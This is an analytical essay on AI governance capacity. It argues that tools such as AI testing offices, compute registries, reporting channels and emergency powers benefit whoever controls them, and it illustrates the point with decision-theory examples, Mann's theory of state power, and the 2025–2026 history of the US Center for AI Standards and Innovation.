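# AI governance capacity and the power it gives to whoever controls it

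## What governance capacity is and how plans are screened for robustness

A government worried about artificial intelligence can forbid something now, or it can build the means to find out what AI developers are doing and to step in later. One measure of the first kind under discussion in the United States is a ban on AI data centres, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, mentions as a recent proposal. A ban would keep the data centres from being built whether AI turned out to be dangerous or harmless. A measure of the second kind, also under discussion, is a bigger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want CAISI's evaluations to guide the health authorities on biological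 risks, the National Security Agency on cyber attacks, the Treasury on financial risks and the officials who write export controls. A test result settles very little on its own, because the same finding could support a restriction, a release or a decision to leave things alone.

CAISI is part of governance capacity, which is the standing means of learning about AI development or acting on it. These means include staff, data, access to companies and their models, legal powers and procedures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is one function that a government can apply to one target (such as containing a model already in use), from capacity, which is the government's stock of such functions.

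Four kinds of capacity recur in AI policy plans. Testing bodies examine AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, especially frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Registries record who holds large amounts of compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run AI systems. Officials learn about accidents and risks through reporting channels, either from companies that are legally required to report them or from employees whom the law protects against retaliation. Emergency powers let officials order, forbid or take over an activity at short notice without a new statute.

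### Planning without a forecast

Planners usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues give a British example of how this goes wrong. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The country's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Novel risks from advanced AI can easily fall outside such limits.

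A further difficulty with AI is that forecasters disagree. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, cites a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months debating the risk of human extinction from AI. The two groups' estimates did not converge, even though the organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other.

Decision theorists call this condition deep uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a paper on climate policy, defines it as a situation in which the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works or which numbers describe it. The paper's method, robust decision making, tests options against many models of the world without requiring an explicit probability for each. The aim is to find options we would be content with across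 most of what might happen, rather than to predict what will happen. A robustness screen is a procedure that does this by scoring options across several scenarios and favouring those that do acceptably in all of them.

The screen begins with a list of options. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 government capabilities, each pairing a function with a target. The next step is to list scenarios, which multiply quickly as uncertainties are added. Convergence Analysis gets nine scenarios from two uncertainties, which are when artificial general intelligence arrives (in about 5 years, in about 20, or too late, if ever, to disrupt business as usual) and how hard it is to make AI safe (easy, middling or very hard). Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis discusses, started with 14 uncertainties and got 15,116,544 combinations.

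Scoring fifteen million scenarios is impractical, so planners choose a few, and their choice can bias the result. The US emergency agency FEMA once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this bias by fixing three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collecting scenarios for all eight combinations within each of four classes of threat.

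The third step is to score every option in every scenario. In the same paper, raters first ask whether a capability applies, whether a government could deploy it in time and whether anything else could serve the same purpose. They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. The planner still needs a rule for choosing an option from these scores.

### Three decision rules

Write *a* for an option, *s* for a scenario and u(a, s) for the score of that option in that scenario.

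- **Highest expected value.** Give each scenario a probability p(s), weight the scores by it, and choose the option with the largest Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s).
- **Best worst case**, or maximin. Look only at each option's lowest score, minₛ u(a, s), and choose the option for which that score is highest.
- **Smallest maximum regret.** Regret is how much worse an option does in a given scenario than the best option available there: r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s), where *b* runs over all the options. Find each option's largest regret, maxₛ r(a, s), and choose the option for which it is smallest.

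Of the rules, only expected value needs probabilities. An invented example with scores out of ten shows how the rules work and why capacity tends to do well under them.

| Option | Slow, harmless progress | Fast, dangerous progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ban new data centres | 2 | 8 |
| Build a testing office | 8 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 9 | 0 |

Doing nothing scores higher than the testing office if progress is slow, and the ban scores higher if progress is fast. But the office has the best worst-case score, at 6, compared with 2 for the ban and 0 for doing nothing. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 2, compared with 7 for the ban and 8 for doing nothing. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected values are 2 + 6p for the ban, 8 − 2p for the office and 9 − 9p for doing nothing. The office therefore has the highest expected value for any p between 1/7 and 3/4, so people whose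 estimates of p differ widely within that range can still agree on it.

The rules do not always select the same policy. Suppose there is a third scenario, a catastrophe that almost no policy could soften, in which the ban scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Maximin now selects the ban because of that single point. The regret rule still selects the office, whose largest regret is still 2. Behaviour of this sort is why *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), another work from climate economics, complains that the max-min choice is often too conservative.

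Writers on AI policy use these terms more loosely. In Mengesha and colleagues' scheme, a capability passes the "no-regret" test in a scenario if it applies there, helps at least moderately and does not have side effects of the worst grade. The test does not compare the capability with the best alternative, so it does not measure regret as just defined. Fist and colleagues call their recommendations "low-regret" because they meet a checklist of five criteria, which involves no calculation. This does not count against the recommendations, but it means that the label depends entirely on which criteria are on the checklist.

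### How capacity comes out as the robust choice

The fullest argument of this kind is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. They start from four assumptions: that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that the institutions for doing so take years to build. They conclude that governments should hold off on heavy regulation and spend heavily on reporting rules, whistleblower protection, model evaluations and expert staff. They write that this strategy is appealing because it promises to "work well in a wide variety of futures". It would help a government whether it ends up running a crash programme to build advanced AI or hopes to keep development open and decentralised.

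Much of the argument depends on cost. Winter and Bullock say an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They add that even if there is a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the spending many times over. This expected-value calculation allows for only two results, benefit and waste, and an option whose worst result is a wasted budget will pass almost any screen.

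Fist and colleagues reach similar advice on the narrower question of how to respond to AI systems that increasingly carry out AI research themselves. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing such work. The IFP team was unsure whether slowing down would be worthwhile, so it looked for measures that would "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if the danger never materialised. Its 23 recommendations include incident reporting, visibility into sales of US chips, and a CAISI with 184 staff and at least $84 million a year.

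Some people who want far more drastic action also support building capacity. Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development. They propose first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. They argue that even readers who doubt that AI could escape human control should want it, because the ability to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. But an Off Switch needs much more power than an evaluation office, since it must be able to stop people from developing AI, and this makes it harder to accept the claim that it suits every scenario.

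Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of AI regulation and the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is at the other end. "You can do small things now, but you can't take big ambitious steps yet," he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 and supported its successor, a transparency law, a year later.

Crisis exercises provide some practical evidence for the testing part of the programme. In those described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, officials who had only the developer's account of its own model could not assess the risk with confidence. Participants came away wanting independent technical capacity. A simulated crisis is weak evidence about a real one, but officials in a real crisis would probably do no better with the same information.

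### Who runs the institution

The example table above has a row for the testing office but no entry for the person in charge of it. Published analyses are usually organized the same way. *Advanced AI Governance*, a broad literature review, groups strategic uncertainties under three headings: the technology, the actors who will develop and deploy it, and the conditions that make governance measures viable. It has no separate heading for the aims of whoever will run the governing institutions.

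Some authors do consider the problem. Fist and colleagues' fifth criterion is that governments should avoid setting up a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Barnett and Scher rate each of their geopolitical scenarios for the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate their own preferred path as middling on this risk, worse than on war, misuse or loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues include a class of scenarios about concentrated power, and one of their rules is to include a capability only if using it takes state money and effort and does not endanger third parties. But every cell in their table records what a government could do to meet a crisis, and the score is the same whichever government it is.

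Winter and Bullock go furthest in addressing misuse. They concede that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. Otherwise they rely on oversight by elected officials (in the United States, Congress and the White House) and on a judgement that harm from a very good evaluation office is "quite unlikely". They may be right, but that judgement is not part of the robustness screen, and misuse could come from the White House itself.

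The missing entry is the controller, meaning the person or body that can direct a piece of capacity at a given time, regardless of who formally holds it. We can reason about this entry using three model controllers. A steward uses capacity to reduce the risks of AI, a racer uses it to get ahead of rivals, and an entrencher uses it to stay in power. Anyone who writes 8 and 6 beside the testing office is tacitly assuming that a steward controls it. A tool is scenario-neutral if it is useful across many possible courses of AI development. It is a separate question whether the same quality makes the tool useful to a racer or an entrencher.

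Real controllers mix these types. Seven of Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations aim to extend the American lead over China, through measures such as tighter chip controls and more electricity for data centres. These are a racer's policies, but they defend them on a steward's grounds, arguing that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. An official could carry out all seven for a racer's reasons, a steward's, or both, and the balance between those reasons could shift after an election without any change in the law.

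## Why a tool useful in every scenario is useful to every controller

The testing office did well in the invented example because the decision about how to use its findings could wait. Whoever eventually makes that decision may not share the planners' goals. Here is the worry as an argument in six steps.

1. Governance capacity adds to the actions a controller can take and removes none.
2. A controller picks, from the available actions, the one that best serves its own aims.
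3. So no controller is worse off for having the capacity.
4. A controller is better off if at least one new action serves its aims better than anything it could do before. A general-purpose tool adds many actions, so most controllers will gain.
5. The public lives with whatever action the controller picks, and the controller's aims may differ from the public interest.
6. So the public gains only as far as the controller's aims track the public interest.

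Plans for AI governance capacity mostly stop at the fourth step, with a steward taken for granted.

### The argument in symbols

Let A be the set of actions that a controller c can take without the tool, and let B be the actions that the tool adds. Write u_c(a) for how well action a serves c's aims. The value of c's position is the score of the best action available:

V(c, A) = max of u_c(a) over all a in A.

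With the tool, c chooses from A and B together. Every action in A is still there, so c can always do what it would have done anyway, and the maximum cannot fall:

V(c, A ∪ B) ≥ V(c, A).

The left side is strictly larger whenever some action b in B has u_c(b) > V(c, A). The proof works for any u_c, so it covers a steward, a racer and an entrencher.

Let w(a) measure how well an action a serves the public. If c would pick a without the tool and a′ with it, the public's gain is w(a′) − w(a). This gain can be negative, even though c likes a′ at least as much as a.

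An invented example shows how far apart the two gains can be. Suppose the controller can only leave developers alone without a testing office, and the office adds three more possible actions. This assumes the controller can act on the office's findings, so the office is more than an advisory body. The scores are out of ten, and the steward's scores are assumed to match the public's.

| Action | Steward and public | Racer | Entrencher |
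|---|---|---|---|
| Leave developers alone | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Make developers fix dangerous models | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Give the military first use of the strongest models | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Hold up models from companies that criticise the government | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The steward orders the fixes, the racer turns to the military, and the entrencher targets its critics. Each gains five points from the office, so all three would vote to build it. The public gains five points under the steward and one under the racer, but loses three under the entrencher.

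### When more options hurt the controller

The inequality assumes the rest of the world stays fixed, so it can fail if other people react to what the controller is able to do. In the classic example from political economy, a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. People who expect confiscation invest less, so a ruler with unlimited power may end up with less to tax than one with limited power. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, concluded that thriving markets need limited government, meaning political institutions that credibly commit the state to honouring economic and political rights. He traced how such institutions arose in England and the United States, and gave federalism much of the credit.

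An AI company that voluntarily shows an unreleased model to a testing body is in a position similar to the investor's. If it expects officials to use what they learn as leverage against it, it will show them less, so a controller with a reputation for misuse may get less information. This protection is only partial, because it depends on cooperation being voluntary and on companies foreseeing the misuse. It also doesn't cover records that an earlier, more trusted controller has already collected.

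Capacity sometimes takes an action away from its controller. Once an office has reported that a model is dangerous, the politicians it answers to can no longer claim that nobody knew, and a controller who values that excuse may prefer to have no office. A controller also gains only if the improvement in V exceeds the cost of the tool. Winter and Bullock's example of a few emails a year suggests that this cost is close to nothing for some reporting rules.

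These exceptions weaken the third step from "no controller" to "few controllers". They leave the sixth step alone.

### Scenario-neutral and controller-neutral

Here the scores in a robustness screen depend on both the scenario s and the controller c, so the full notation would be u_c(a, s). A screen varies s and holds c fixed, so the tools that score well are scenario-neutral for that one controller. A tool is controller-neutral if it raises V for many different controllers. A tool can have either property without the other.

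A legal duty on the testing office to publish its results would be useful whether AI progress is slow and harmless or fast and dangerous. In the first case, published results reassure people and weaken the case for needless rules. In the second, they give hospitals, banks and other governments warning. A steward would welcome the duty in both cases, but a secretive controller would not, because it could no longer withhold results. Racers could no longer keep findings from their rivals, and entrenchers could no longer hide bad news about a friendly company. In the notation, the duty removes actions from the set, so the proof that V cannot fall does not apply to it.

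Some discretion remains even here. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon shouldn't be published, so the law would need an exception for dangerous findings. Whoever applies that exception would then have a reason to call an embarrassing finding dangerous.

However, a tool can be controller-neutral without being scenario-neutral. Almost any controller would like to have the power to take over an AI project that is far ahead of all the others, but that power is of little use when half a dozen companies are about equally advanced.

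Being useful in every scenario and being useful to every controller are different properties, but they tend to go together because of how planners cope with uncertainty. Planners can write a fixed rule that does well in every scenario they can think of, or they can give officials discretion to respond to whatever happens. They will often choose discretion, because fixed rules need foresight that planners lack under deep uncertainty. A successor with different aims can then use that discretion to pursue them, whereas a fixed rule would have been an obstacle.

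### Power to reach people and power to command them

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's Red Queen had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. She could have anyone at hand beheaded, but anyone out of her sight was fairly safe. A modern state can tax income at source, call up information about everybody and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day, but in a democracy its leaders answer to voters, financiers and the law.

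Combining the two gives four types of state, here with Mann's examples.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval Europe | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann says that a bureaucracy is highly capable of organising but "cannot set its own goals", which describes a compute registry quite well. Registries, testing bodies and reporting channels add to infrastructural power. Emergency powers come closer to despotic power because they are meant to let officials skip the usual negotiation.

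Mann also claims that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every epoch. If that pattern holds, a state that builds tracking and reporting systems under mild rulers will probably still have them when harsher ones arrive. Mann treats the two kinds of power as separate dimensions, but he thinks a state that can enforce more rules is more likely to end up with despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. According to *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later article on the United States, infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though civil society also influences the state.

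A new ruler may not inherit the machinery intact, because some of it works well only while the people it affects are willing to take part. Mann thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and he points out that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

### Which tools keep their value in new hands

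That suggests two tests for grading the four kinds of AI governance tool. A tool keeps more of its value for a new controller with different aims if it gives its controller wide discretion, and if it keeps working when staff, companies and informants stop cooperating. The grades below are judgements based on those tests, and nobody has measured them.

| Tool | Value that survives | What carries over | What a new controller may lose |
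|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Nearly all | Legal authority to give orders, with wide discretion over when and why | Some force, if courts or companies resist |
| Compute registries | Most | A stored record of who holds which chips | Accuracy, as chips move and owners stop reporting honestly |
| Testing bodies | About half | Test methods, past results and any legal right of access | Expert staff, voluntary access and outside trust in the results |
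| Reporting channels | Some from company reports, little from whistleblowers | Past reports, including the names of the people who made them | Fresh reports from people who distrust the recipient |

Emergency powers rank highest because their value is in the authority itself. The next office-holder gets that authority on their first day and needs no specialists to interpret it.

A registry of chip owners needs a little more upkeep, but it is as useful for pressuring those owners as for checking on them. Assessing the tools one at a time can also understate the power they give a controller, because each can make up for what another lacks. A registry by itself cannot stop anyone from doing anything, and an order to shut down data centres is hard to enforce if officials do not know where they are. Two tools that each look fairly harmless may therefore be much more useful together to someone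 trying to entrench their power.

Testing bodies sit in the middle because much of their value depends on people. Evaluators can resign, and a safety certificate will reassure few customers if everyone believes the office that issued it is under orders. How much this protects the public depends on the new controller's aims. A racer who wants to know which model is best at finding software flaws needs competent testers but not public trust, while an entrencher who wants a pretext for blocking a model can manage with bad tests.

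Whistleblower channels keep the least value when control changes hands, because they depend on the trust of people who are taking a risk. Employees stay silent if they fear that the recipient will side with the company or punish them for reporting. The exception is the file of people who came forward under the old management, which the new management could use against them.

### What seeking capacity reveals about the seeker

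If stewards, racers and entrenchers all gain from capacity, then the fact that somebody is trying to get it tells an outsider very little about which of them it is. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds that a person is a steward rather than an entrencher, after we see them seeking capacity, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(seeks capacity | steward) / P(seeks capacity | entrencher).

If both are almost certain to seek it, the ratio is close to one and we have learned almost nothing.

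In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, made a similar point about the people who campaign on AI risk. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, withholding research and model weights, and recruiting students. Without accusing anyone of being selfish, he argued that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives, because sincere and self-interested people would do the same things.

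Ngo also claimed that the world defends itself against power-seeking, whatever the motives behind it. People judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power and discount the arguments for it, which he thought useful because arguments are often excuses. He counted the open-source AI movement among these reactions. He expected the struggles to get harder as control over AI became more valuable and attracted people who are extremely good at winning power. He advised working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

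The post gives examples but no measurements, so its claim that this community seeks power more than comparable ones rests on Ngo's impression. He acknowledged that large AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. One commenter proposed that the community could instead get better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative. An outsider would have even less reason to trust a group that followed this advice, which supports Ngo's point.

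A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong was harsher and gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute its facts, but thought Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming partisan once voters care about it, at least without changes to the American electoral system. This is a serious objection to the advice. Partisanship would also make the underlying problem worse, because in a polarised country the next controller is more likely to want something very different from the last.

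### Vague terms and narrow bans

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, extended Ngo's suspicion of advocates to the laws those advocates ask for. The Dwarkesh Podcast released his essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, on 11 March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

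Patel argues that a statute built on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" would give a power-hungry leader a "fully loaded bazooka". Such a leader could call a model manipulative if it tells users the government's tariffs are misguided, a threat to national security if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk if it is trained to refuse unconstitutional orders. As a precedent, Patel cites the word "relevant" in the Patriot Act of 2001, which American officials used to justify collecting the records of every phone call in the country.

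In the notation used earlier, a vague term enlarges B because the controller can choose any reading that a court will tolerate, and each reading makes another action available.

The set can also grow after a law has passed, even if nobody amends the law. Patel says that American agencies are already allowed to buy and read much of the data that people share with banks and phone companies, and have lacked only the staff to use it. He estimates that AI could watch all of the country's 100 million surveillance cameras for about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (units of model input) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price to fall tenfold annually. The arithmetic is right, but the rate of decline is a forecast, and the estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage. A planner who judges a registry by what officials can do with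 it today may similarly underestimate what they could do with it later.

Patel would instead ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyber attacks, that would be unacceptable if a human did them, and pass laws limiting what the government itself may do with AI. This keeps B small, but a ban has to name the use beforehand, and the case for governance capacity began from the difficulty of doing that. His approach would trade some robustness across scenarios for more robustness across controllers. Patel concedes that some regulation is inevitable, that it could help companies coordinate on safety, and that he does not know how to design a version that would not tempt a government to take control.

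Patel's charge is strongest against a power to approve or forbid models, and weaker against a body that only tests and publishes, which cannot impose a verdict. It also relies on his expectation that many companies will stay close to the frontier. If only one could build overwhelming weapons, he says, leaving it in private hands would be unacceptable. But he doubts that the state would do better as things stand: "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence."

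### Courts, tax offices and accountability

All six steps still hold if we replace "testing office" with "court" or "tax office". Judges enforce bad laws as well as good ones, and a tax office has records of what everybody earns. Mann notes that no state before about 1850 could assess income and wealth at source without the consent of the taxpayer or of the neighbours. If the argument condemns institutions that nearly everyone wants to keep, something must be wrong with it.

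The best reply is that the argument applies to courts and tax offices without condemning them. Its conclusion is that the public's gain depends on the controller, and for a court that gain may be large under almost anybody. Mann knew of no society beyond a primitive level of development that had lasted long without a state. The public is so badly off without any courts that even a self-serving ruler's courts may be an improvement. Going without an AI testing office does not leave the public so badly off. People have also had centuries to watch how courts and tax offices work under bad rulers and to constrain them accordingly, while CAISI is about three years old. So the objection works against anyone who treats the six steps as a sufficient reason not to build something, but not against those who treat them as a reason to ask what each controller would do with it.

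The same reply answers a charge of hypocrisy. When people who had called for government oversight of AI sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked them for opposing government control as soon as they got it. Wiblin (2026), who has called for such oversight for years, replied that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. His position is consistent, but the town should have considered the risk of bribery when it wrote the rules giving the chief that power. Wiblin makes much the same point about the military when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits on the use of AI as a guard against a less scrupulous successor.

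Another objection is that the model has one person choosing freely from a menu, while real officials face judges, legislators, journalists and voters. Mann thought that elected leaders and bureaucrats in capitalist democracies have little power to overturn the basic rules. A weak state is also dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that advanced AI could push a country out of what Acemoglu and Robinson call the "narrow corridor" of liberty, which lies between a despotic state and an absent one. This could happen through surveillance and control by the state, or through the spread of powerful AI to groups that the state can no longer govern.

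The model can include all of this. A court order removes an action from the set, and the prospect of punishment lowers the action's score. In the table of invented scores, the entrencher gets 8 from delaying its critics' models and 5 from its next best choice, which is giving the military first use. An expected penalty of more than three points makes it switch, and the public gains one point instead of losing three. Accountability can therefore reverse the result, so anyone assessing a tool should include it.

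They cannot treat it as fixed, however. Bullock and colleagues list the transformation of democratic feedback among the ways advanced AI could upset the balance, so the checks may weaken just as the tools get stronger. A penalty also deters only if exposure is likely enough. If the entrencher would lose ten points when exposed, the chance of exposure must be above 30 per cent to change its choice, and a controller who decides who sees the test results has considerable influence over that chance.

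## Testing bodies and who decides what their results are used for

The developer of an unreleased AI model gives evaluators access to it, the evaluators test it and write up the result, somebody receives that result, and somebody decides what to do about it. The evaluators control only the testing and the write-up. Whoever controls access, the list of recipients and the final decision can put an honest and competent test to very different uses.

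### One test from access to decision

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A steward wants the safeguards off to see what the model could do for someone who gets around them. A racer gets an early look at the strongest commercial models and can start planning military uses. An entrencher gets a model that won't refuse to help watch opponents, if the agreement lets officials use it for anything besides testing.

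CAISI evaluates models with other agencies through TRAINS, a taskforce on national security testing that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, which include the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. A steward needs these specialists because a nuclear laboratory can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds alarming. A racer needs them too, because the NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its staff could learn from a test which model would help with either job. An entrencher would care more about choosing which companies to test, and how hard. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which keeps attack methods away from criminals but prevents outsiders from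 checking the work.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how one result can have several uses. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. CAISI found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop code for exploiting software flaws. A steward could use this finding to urge hospitals to update their software sooner. A racer would learn how large the American lead is, and a criminal would learn which free model to download. If the model were American and unreleased, the same finding could justify delaying its release while software companies fix the flaws, or give an entrencher a pretext for holding up a critic's product.

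How a test result is used also depends on who receives it. A developer that learns of a weakness in its model can repair it, but an intelligence agency that learns of it first might prefer to exploit it. A short list of recipients is poor evidence of bad motives. An entrencher would like to be the only recipient, but a steward may also want a short list, so that a working attack method isn't published before the weakness is repaired.

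CAISI has no power over the decision. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### From the renaming to the classified tests

CAISI dates from the Biden administration. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it a new mission, which included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This moved the centre towards helping America compete in AI. The Biden administration already had that aim when it set up the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024, describing the work as a way to maintain American leadership in AI.

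The centre also had trouble releasing its results before anyone ordered it to stop. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds. This is one insider's account, and it describes indecision rather than suppression, though the effect was much the same for anyone waiting for a warning.

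Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had him asked to resign after realising where he had worked. A government could reasonably worry about a director testing his recent employer, but the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. *Transformer* attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and signed off on the May agreements.

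Those agreements were renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. NIST listed several purposes for them, such as encouraging voluntary improvements to products and informing the government about "the state of international AI competition". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The same month, *Transformer* reports, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the three agreements and gave no explanation.

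On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI, and the director of NIST is only one of the officials the three agencies must consult.

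The order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A steward can use this process to let hospitals and banks find flaws in their software before attackers do. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, and an official who helps choose the partners can use it to reward friends.

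The order rules out one obvious danger by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes a case in which the 30 days run out and the testers still disagree with the developer. The company could apparently release the model anyway, but it would know that this might bring legal and financial retaliation. The Brennan Center also notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, which makes it an odd choice for a demanding new job.

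### The halt in publication

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, which came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would carry on testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort" but did not address the pause.

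The security case for this is reasonable. A detailed report on how a model breaks into software could help an attacker, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than a standards agency does. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the aim of securing critical infrastructure and the NSA's expertise when he wrote to the White House on 26 June, but he wanted CAISI to keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models help American businesses avoid them. His case for openness therefore rests partly on competition with China. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models to cover.

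Two reports on Chinese models still came out during the halt. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and later that month the American and British testing bodies released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both reports discuss cyber ability, the subject on which secrecy seems easiest to defend. One fair explanation is that criminals can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, so a public warning about it mostly helps defenders, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might tell attackers something they could not find out alone. The same pattern would appear if officials simply wanted to publicise the faults of Chinese products and keep quiet about American ones.

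Neither explanation accounts for every case. Representative Ro Khanna complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Those results wouldn't help a hacker, and a government racing China on AI would be happy to publicize them. Khanna linked the gap to the lack of a permanent director, which may be the full explanation. Fall had resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST was filling in. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim.

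The review framework was due by 1 August, and a White House official told Semafor that it was finished on time. On 4 August the administration went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the administration had no plans to show it to anyone else. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The same day, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released a letter in which senators argued that national security itself required a clear public framework.

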